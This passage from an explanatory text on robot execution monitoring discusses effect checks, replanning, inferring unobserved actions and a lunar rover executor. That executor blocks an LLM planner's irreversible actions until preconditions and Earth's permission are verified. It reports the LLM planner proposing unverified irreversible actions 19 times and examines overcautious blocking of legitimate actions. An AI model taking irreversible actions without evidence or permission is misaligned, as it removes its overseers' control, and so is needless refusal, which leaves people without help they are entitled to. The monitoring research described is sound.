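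*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) replaces *EvoPlan*'s last line with a measurement by a vision-language model, used in the same way as in *ViPlan*. If the model detects that the robot is not holding the cup it was meant to pick up, the program records that observation instead of the assumed effect, and then the planner starts again.

PLANEX needed to observe effects directly, which is not always possible. Konečný, Stock and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics*, consider a robot that picks up a mug. Its camera may not be able to tell whether the mug is in the gripper, but a gripper that cannot close completely must be holding something. If the gripper closes completely at the start, the mug stayed on the counter. If it is blocked at first but closes completely before the action ends, the mug slipped out on the way up. Konečný and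 colleagues demonstrated both failures in a simulator with perfect object recognition, but did not measure how often the method works.

The hospital could apply the same test to a switch in the lock, which should close during "lock cabinet" and stay closed. The engineer also has to choose how long the monitor waits for an effect. A monitor with no time limit tolerates slow sensors, but it can never detect that an action has failed. For the lock, a limit of a second or two seems reasonable, and the robot would wait at the station until then.

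In *Visual search and recognition for robot task execution and monitoring*, Mauro, Puja and colleagues (2019) tested a real robot and recorded a failure whenever the camera's view did not match an action's postconditions. In one run, the robot dropped a spray bottle it was supposed to hand to someone. The program detected that the robot was no longer holding the bottle and started a search. In simulation, the trained search found its target within 50 steps in 88% of episodes, compared with 3% for random movements. Grasping failed often, and those failures were the hardest to recover from. Handovers rarely failed, which Mauro and colleagues attribute mainly to the person adapting to the robot. A hospital robot cannot rely on a drowsy patient to do the same.

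Effect checks are subject to the perception errors described in the previous section, so their thresholds matter too. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a system that revises its model of the world by experiment, counts an expected effect as unmet only if it is more likely false than true. This rule is sensible for deciding whether two glued blocks have separated, but it could let a robot leave a cabinet that it considered only 51% likely to be locked.

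### Continuing, rechecking and replanning

A surprise does not always require a new plan. A nurse might lock the cabinet herself after the robot has taken the medicine. The robot's next action, "lock cabinet", is then no longer executable, but the rest of the plan still works. A program can recognize this by regression, which works backwards from the goal to find what must be true before each remaining action. Let N be the set of facts needed after action a, and let a delete none of them. The facts needed before it are

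N′ = (N \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

where pre(a) here includes any condition that a norm places on the action, as well as facts that must be false. For the last four actions of the hospital's plan, this gives the following.

| Continue from | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| lock cabinet | robot at station; cabinet not locked; m in tray; p in room 4 |
| go to room 4 | robot at station; cabinet locked; m in tray; p in room 4 |
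| check identity of p | robot at room 4; m in tray; p in room 4 |
| hand m to p | robot at room 4; m in tray; p in room 4; identity of p checked |

After the nurse locks the cabinet, the state matches the second row, so the robot can skip one action and go. If the medicine falls out in the corridor, no row matches and the robot needs a new plan. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) extends this method to derived predicates such as "exit blocked". Its experiments alter the state at a random step and test whether some later part of the plan still reaches the goal.

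The table has to include the norms. Without them, the second row would omit the cabinet and the fourth would omit the identity check. A monitor that always continued from the latest possible action would then skip both "lock cabinet" and the identity check on arrival, reducing the compliant plan to the four-action plan that the program had rejected.

When the robot needs a new plan, the program has to check it against the norms, as it did the first plan. It also has to give the planner any outstanding obligations and their deadlines along with the current state. Suppose the robot has five minutes to lock the cabinet and replans after four. If the planner receives only the current state, it may allow five more minutes instead of the one that remains.

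The planner also needs a record of what failed, or it may propose the same action again, so *EvoPlan* adds failure facts to the planning problem. With "lock needs attention" in the state, the hospital's planner could stop trying the bolt and look for a plan in which the robot calls the pharmacy and waits. One retry may still be worthwhile, because if failures were independent, a bolt that fails one time in fifty would fail twice in a row only one time in 2,500, although a jammed bolt will fail every time.

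Replanning time depends on the planner. *EvoPlan*'s robot stood still for 18 seconds in each of two office runs while a language model repaired its plan, and in one set of simulated missions each repair took 50 to 80 seconds. In other simulated runs, the classical planner Fast Downward took a median of about 0.1 seconds to replan, which is one more reason to give the hospital robot a classical planner.

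### When the robot stops

Many monitors stop execution when they detect a problem. By default, *EMPIRIC* ends the sequence of skills when an effect is unmet. In *FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, a monitor repeatedly checks whether a skill is in progress, has succeeded or has failed. A failure interrupts the skill and starts a recovery program. SafeGate's abort conditions serve a similar purpose.

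Stopping is simple and people can predict it, and it is usually right for a slow robot in an empty corridor. But a robot that stops in front of exit 2 blocks a fire exit, and one that stops halfway through a handover may be gripping a box that the patient is also holding. Deadlines also keep running, so a robot that stops beside an open cabinet will eventually break the five-minute rule.

Tests can fail to reveal these drawbacks. *EvoPlan* also used its formula to filter the movements of two navigation programs among simulated people. With the filter, the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one program and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other. The simulator recorded a collision only when the robot tried to move and something blocked it. It recorded nothing if a person walked into a stationary robot, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect collision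 score. However, the filter replaced a rejected movement with the available one that had the best score, which could be a turn or a step forward, instead of simply stopping the robot. The programs reached their goals about as often as before.

Sometimes a robot has no acceptable movement available. In five simulated factory missions with 9 to 15 pedestrians, the robot in *EvoPlan* collided once, when a dense group left it without an admissible new plan in time.

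Stopping therefore needs its own norms. The hospital could treat "halt at x" as an action whose effect is that the robot stays at x, and have the program test it in every state of the plan. If halting would violate a norm in any state, the plan needs a short fallback for that state, such as clearing the doorway before stopping. The program also has to test points along the route, since the robot passes exit 2 during "go from station to room 4".

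If the robot cannot stop without violating a norm, the hospital can use contrary-to-duty obligations. A robot that has blocked an exit must move clear if its wheels work, and call for help if they don't. For the half-finished handover, the right response depends on why the robot stopped. If its arm has overheated, it should let go of the box. If it is no longer confident that the person is p, letting go would complete the forbidden handover, so it should keep a gentle hold on the box and call a nurse.

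### Inferring actions that nobody saw

The monitor described so far is part of the robot. A hospital may also want an independent program that monitors several robots, but cameras will not cover every corridor. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* uses the preconditions and postconditions of actions to work out what a robot must have done out of view.

In the office example, a norm forbids robots from entering an occupied office. Robots 1, 2 and 3 start in offices a, d and e, and each must move to a neighbouring office at every step. At the first step, a camera records robot 1 going from a to b. At the next step, another camera records robot 3 going from a to b. That move has the precondition that robot 3 is in a, so its unobserved first move must have been from e to a. Robot 1 was still in a when that first move began, so robot 3 broke the norm.

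The monitor cannot determine where robot 2 went, but the robot broke the norm either way, because from d it could reach only a or e and both were occupied. The paper calls this violation "discovered" and robot 3's "identified". It notes that cases like robot 2's, where no move is permitted, can help reveal badly designed norms.

An exhaustive version of the method searches for every combination of moves that fits the evidence and accepts only the moves that all these combinations share. The computation it needs grows exponentially, so the paper adds an approximate version that lists the possible moves of each robot separately. The table shows the share of violations detected in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots.

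| Corridors with cameras | Observed moves only | Approximate method: identified | Approximate method: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

In small buildings, the exhaustive version did almost exactly as well as the approximate one. It had a clearer advantage in random scenarios with many norms and with actions that depended on one another. With 60% of actions observed, it detected 68% of violations, compared with 55% for the approximate version and 42% for a monitor that used only what it observed.

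In the hospital, if a camera in room 4 recorded the robot handing over m, the program could infer from that alone that m had been in the tray, and so that the robot had taken it from the cabinet. But this inference assumes that actions always have their declared effects and that only the monitored robots' actions change the state. If a nurse put the medicine in the tray, the program would wrongly conclude that the robot had opened the cabinet. If the bolt was faulty, the program could wrongly conclude that the robot had left the cabinet locked.

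Incomplete observation also limits which verdicts the monitor can reach. One recorded or inferred action can be enough to show that a robot broke a prohibition or met an obligation. But the monitor has to know all the robots' actions at that step to establish that no robot broke a prohibition, or that some robot failed to meet an obligation, and its verdict is "unknown" until it knows them.

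## Stricter evidence before irreversible actions

A monitor can work out afterwards that a robot gave medicine to the wrong person, but by then the person may have swallowed it, so the robot needs good evidence before the handover. If it had to verify every condition of every action, however, it would spend much of its time on facts that rarely matter, such as whether the tray is empty. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose that the evidence required for an action should depend on whether the robot can undo it.

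Their simulated rover maintains an uncrewed outpost near the Moon's south pole. In one mission, a module inside a power unit has failed, and the spare listed in the inventory is unusable. The only working modules are in units that are switched on. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so flight rules require approval from Earth. A language model plans the repair step by step, and a separate program, the executor, decides which steps the rover may carry out.

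### Two standards of evidence

The executor keeps a knowledge state, κ, which gives every predicate one of three values: true (T), false (F) or undecided (U). At the start, only facts that the engineers trust, such as the surveyed positions of the equipment, are T or F. Only measurements can change κ, not the inventory or the planner's claims. After each action, the sensors classify each declared effect as verified, refuted or unverified. An unverified effect becomes U, even if it was T or F before the action.

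Let pre(a) be the set of preconditions of action a. The expression κ ⊨ l means that condition l is true according to κ, and κ ⊨ ¬l means that it is false according to κ. The executor admits an action under these rules:

- Reversible action: for every l in pre(a), κ ⊭ ¬l
- Irreversible action: for every l in pre(a), κ ⊨ l

A reversible action may run unless a precondition is known to be false, and an irreversible one may run only when every precondition is known to have the value the action needs. The two rules differ only when a precondition is undecided. If the hospital robot isn't sure that medicine m is in the cabinet, it may still try to take it, because a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. If it isn't sure of p's identity, it must not hand over the medicine, because that action is irreversible.

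The rover may guess each fact only once. If a reversible action fails after the rover has guessed a precondition, the executor requires a measurement before the rover relies on that fact again.

This is a coarse version of the earlier formula for choosing a threshold based on how harmful each of two mistakes would be. It uses reversibility as a rough guide to how harmful a wrong approval would be.

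### Permission from Earth

Approval from Earth is one of the preconditions for removing a module from a live unit. It starts as undecided. No action by the rover can make it true, and only a request to the ground can establish its value. The executor needs no special procedure for permissions, because the rule that stops the rover from placing cargo on a stand it has not examined also stops it from removing a module before a reply arrives from Earth.

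Treating permission as a precondition can make a forbidden action look impossible (discussed in the section on stating norms). The executor avoids some of this confusion by storing a refusal as the answer to a particular request. It can therefore report a refusal from Earth separately from the rover's failure to read a label.

Each measurement takes time, and some have a deadline. Reading the label on an item, called its serial plate, takes 5.7 seconds. A ground request takes 308.5 seconds, of which 300 are for a flight controller's review. In most missions, Earth sets 925 seconds after the start and does not rise again for 13.4 days. The rover must therefore send the request by

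925 − 308.5 = 616.5 seconds

Suppose that at 612 seconds the rover still needs a plate reading and permission. If it sends the request first, the reply arrives at 920.5 seconds and the plate reading ends at 926.2. Earth has set by then, but the rover can read a plate without contact with Earth. If it reads the plate first, it finishes at 617.7 seconds, 1.2 seconds too late to send the request. The steps add up to 314.2 seconds in either order, so comparing total durations would not show that only the first order works.

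The executor solves this by searching for the cheapest sequence of measurements σ₁, …, σₖ that settles all the undecided preconditions U and meets every deadline:

c*(U, t) = min [c(σ₁) + … + c(σₖ)]

Here t is the current time and c(σ) is the time that measurement σ takes. Few preconditions are undecided at once, so the executor can try every order. If no order is possible, the rover stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. The executor names the blocked action, and a proof shows that no policy relying on the same kind of evidence could safely carry it out later in the mission. The proof assumes that every fact except permissions has a sensor without a deadline.

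The executor cannot ensure that the planner proposes the request in time. In two of three runs of the repair with the early deadline, the planner made the request in time and the rover finished the job. In the third, the planner first proposed the request at 723.5 seconds, and the executor stopped the rover a tenth of a second later. The simulation also paused the clock during calls to the language model. These calls took a median of 744 seconds per run, so with a running clock, the rover would miss this deadline more often unless the model were much faster.

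### The safety theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, the preconditions of every irreversible action are true when the rover starts it. These preconditions include permission, so the rover never removes a module from a live unit before Earth has agreed. The theorem holds for any planner and any inventory, even if the planner invents facts and every entry in the inventory is wrong.

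The proof shows that κ never contains a false T or F when the executor checks an action:

1. At the start, κ contains only trusted facts, which are true by assumption.
2. A measurement adds only true values. After an action, a verified or refuted effect also gets its true value, while an unverified effect becomes U, which claims nothing.
3. Facts outside the action's declared effects stay the same in the world and in κ. The exceptions are facts that can change by themselves, such as a breaker tripping, and the executor reads these again before each check.
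4. An irreversible action starts only if all its preconditions are true according to κ, so they are also true in the world.

Step 2 assumes that conclusive measurements are correct. Step 3 assumes that actions change only what their descriptions list, so omissions in the descriptions can invalidate the guarantee. Step 3 also assumes that nothing relevant changes between the last reading and the start of the action.

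The assumption about changes is much easier to satisfy on the Moon than in a hospital. At the outpost, equipment telemetry automatically reports every fact that can change by itself, before every action. A ward has no automatic signal that always reports when a patient leaves a bed or a doctor cancels a prescription. The study also treats Earth's answer as fixed for the whole mission. If a hospital lets staff withdraw permission, the robot would have to check it again immediately before the handover.

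### Comparison with two other rules

The simulations compared the new rule with two older ones. The first, the K-replanner rule, is named after a planner in Bonet and Geffner's *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* and requires verified preconditions before every action. Brafman and Shani's *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* describes a similarly cautious planner, which follows a plan only while it is safe and then replans. The second, the FF-Replan rule, lets any action run unless a precondition is known to be false.

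Huang and colleagues first ran fast random trials with a search program as the planner, inserting bad plans and false inventory entries. They then tested the rules in a detailed physical simulation with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner. An action counted as hazardous if it was irreversible and at least one of its preconditions was false.

| | K-replanner rule | FF-Replan rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
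| Reversible action needs preconditions that are | verified | not known to be false | not known to be false |
| Irreversible action needs preconditions that are | verified | not known to be false | verified |
| Random trials with a hazardous action (of 21,000 with correct sensing) | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Successful runs in the detailed simulation (of 27) | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Median mission time | 1,097.5 s | 800.9 s | 991.3 s |
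| Median number of physical actions | 32 | 21 | 24 |

The zeros in the random trials mainly show that the program implements the rule correctly, because those trials satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design. The failures of the FF-Replan rule are more informative. Under this rule, 2,033 of the 28,000 random trials in the main set, some of which included sensor errors, contained a hazardous action. Most of these failures occurred because the rule let the rover act when a precondition was still undecided. In 1,405 trials the rover had never checked the false precondition, and in 616 it had checked without reaching a conclusion. False inventory entries caused the other 12, and the deliberately bad plans caused none.

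The language model made the same kind of mistake on its own. In 58 detailed runs under the new rule, it proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the experimenters inserted four more such proposals. The executor blocked all 23. Under the FF-Replan rule, the rover carried out all 21 proposals of this kind, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, it released cargo onto a stand that was already occupied. The cargo fell to the ground, where the rover could not pick it up, so the new rule also helped the rover finish its work.

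In 17 of the 19 cases where the new rule required measurements before an irreversible action, a single plate reading of 5.7 seconds was enough. Huang and colleagues also prove that any safe policy working from the same evidence would have had to spend at least that long. The proof does not cover the time needed to get into position. In one delivery, the rover had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read the plate, and its gripper had to be empty for the reading. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes.

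Too much caution can make a measurement impossible. In 319 random trials, the rover got stuck under the K-replanner rule when it did not know whether its gripper was empty or what it was holding. It had to empty its gripper to read a plate, but before putting the item down it had to verify facts that it could not check with a full gripper. The new rule avoids this by letting the rover put the item down on a guess. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes the same problem in customer service software. Its checking program must approve every search for a customer's identity, because the agent cannot establish it any other way, but must reject order changes until the identity is confirmed. The hospital robot should likewise be able to enter room 4 and scan a wristband before it knows who is in the bed.

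### When the sensors are wrong

The theorem does not cover wrong measurements, so Huang and colleagues introduced them at random in further trials. With error rates from 0.1% to 2%, the new rule allowed no hazardous action in 5,000 trials. At 5%, it allowed a hazardous action in two trials in 1,000, and at 10%, in four in 1,000.

In the detailed simulation, 40 of 5,537 sensor readings (0.72%) disagreed with the simulator's true state. Huang and colleagues interpret the gap between this rate and 5% as a safety margin. But judging by the results at error rates of 5% and 10%, hazardous actions seem to increase in proportion to sensor errors. At 0.72%, this would mean about three hazardous trials in 10,000, too few to show up reliably in the experiment. At that frequency, a hospital robot making 200 deliveries a day would take a hazardous action about once every two and a half weeks.

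The average also covers sensors with very different error rates. Plate readings were wrong 0.57% of the time, while readings of whether the gripper held something were wrong in three of 64 cases, or 4.7%. The random trials treated errors as independent, but one deep shadow could affect several camera readings at once. All these rates come from simulated sensors, so a real rover's rates may differ.

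The third value keeps wrong conclusions rare because the sensors can return it instead of true or false. Of the conclusive results about the effects of actions, 0.26% were wrong. However, the sensors gave conclusive results for only 41% of the effects of removing a module and 68% of those of picking up an item. If a hospital sensor gave an inconclusive result two times in five when identifying patients, it would rarely approve the wrong patient, but nurses would have to handle the inconclusive cases.

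### Reversible on paper

The guarantee covers only actions classified as irreversible, and that classification depends on the action descriptions. In the study, an action is irreversible if the robot cannot return to its previous state using its reversible actions. Only two of the rover's operations qualify: removing a module from a live unit, and handing over cargo at its destination, where the cargo locks into place.

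This definition gives some odd results when applied to the hospital's table of six actions. Handing over medicine is irreversible, as it should be, but taking medicine from the cabinet is too, because no action puts it back. Checking a patient's identity is also irreversible, because no action makes "identity of p checked" false again. These mistakes only make the robot more cautious. An engineer could correct them by adding an action for returning medicine and treating the identity check as a measurement.

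Driving is the more dangerous case. It counts as reversible because going from the station to room 4 and back restores every fact in the robot's description. The lenient rule therefore lets the robot set off even when "corridor clear" is undecided. If the robot breaks a patient's ankle on the way, no predicate records the injury. The basic check from the first section is more cautious, since it counts a missing fact as false and would not let the robot go.

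The cabinet norm has the same problem. If an engineer adds "cabinet locked" to the preconditions of "go" and the switch in the lock gives no clear reading, the robot may leave. It can come back and lock the cabinet later, but it cannot recover morphine that somebody takes in the meantime.

Some actions listed as reversible had permanent results. The rover dropped items in 10 of 196 attempts to pick something up or put it down. In five runs under the new rule, an item ended up where the rover could not retrieve it, and the planner gave up. None of these drops counted as hazardous, because both actions were on the reversible list.

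Several reversible actions can also be dangerous together. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) points out that individually safe actions can form a hazardous sequence. For example, a robot can pick up any parcel it has put down, but if four are in front of an exit when the fire alarm sounds, it may not have time to remove them.

Under the EU's AI Act, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible when assessing the risks of AI systems (reproduced in myctrl.tools, *Article 7.2(i)*). By that standard, an action that injures someone is not easily reversible, even if the robot can drive back to the station afterward.

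### Care work

A robot maintaining equipment can repeat or reverse most of its steps, but in care work the irreversible step is often the purpose of the task. A robot cannot take back a meal that a patient has eaten, undo waking someone, or make a visitor forget a diagnosis. If most actions are irreversible, the new rule becomes almost the same as the K-replanner rule and loses most of its speed advantage.

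Blocking irreversible actions altogether would be worse than requiring stricter evidence for them. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a program that blocks a software agent's action unless it finds an adequate way to undo the action. The agents' task scores rose for four of the six language models on airline bookings but fell for five of the six on online shopping, where the program often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately request. A version that blocked almost every change did about as well on airline bookings as the full program, so the gain may have come from general caution rather than from reasoning about reversibility. The lunar rule has an advantage here because it lets an irreversible action proceed once the evidence is complete.

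Waiting can also do permanent harm. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), on software agents that check actions in advance, argues that wrongly refusing a valid action is recoverable, while the error that the check prevents is not. This is usually true when the action is deleting a file. But a patient having a severe allergic reaction may die while the robot tries to read a wristband. The rule compares the evidence for acting with a fixed standard and doesn't account for the harm from doing nothing.

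### Possible replies

A designer could treat every action as irreversible until someone shows that the robot can undo it. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, describe how a program can calculate from action descriptions whether an action can be undone and at what cost. In their example, a shopping program needs one step to undo adding an item to a basket. After it places an order, getting back to the full basket may require an expensive return and a new search. The item may also be repeatedly unavailable, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. They suggest asking a person before any action whose cost of undoing has no acceptable limit.

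Their program tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. It found a guaranteed way to undo 383 of them at a limited cost and showed that 158 were irreversible, but it could not classify 813, or 43%. If the hospital robot asked a person about every unclassified action, it might ask very often. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) reduces such questions for software agents. By default, the agent asks a person about irreversible actions, but it can stop asking about those covered by an earlier verification of its skill.

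These calculations still use declared effects, so they would also classify driving as reversible. To deal with injuries, the designer could set the standard of evidence for each condition instead of each action. The robot could then drive to room 4 on the assumption that p is there, but only after verifying that the corridor is clear. The proof would still work, since any condition that κ must show as true is true when the action starts. A person can step into the corridor a second later, so the robot would also need a runtime monitor and would have to drive slowly enough to stop in time.

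The designer can also change the task so that less of it is irreversible. Suppose the medicine travels in a locked drawer that opens only at the bedside. Until the drawer opens, the robot can correct a wrong room or patient by driving on, so only opening the drawer requires the strict standard. This would not help with feeding or lifting a patient, where the robot may do something irreversible at any moment.

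For urgent treatment, the hospital could give the identity check a deadline, as the rover does with its request to Earth. If a patient needs a dose by 22:00 and a nurse takes up to ten minutes to arrive, the robot must call one by 21:50, even if it is still trying to read the wristband itself.
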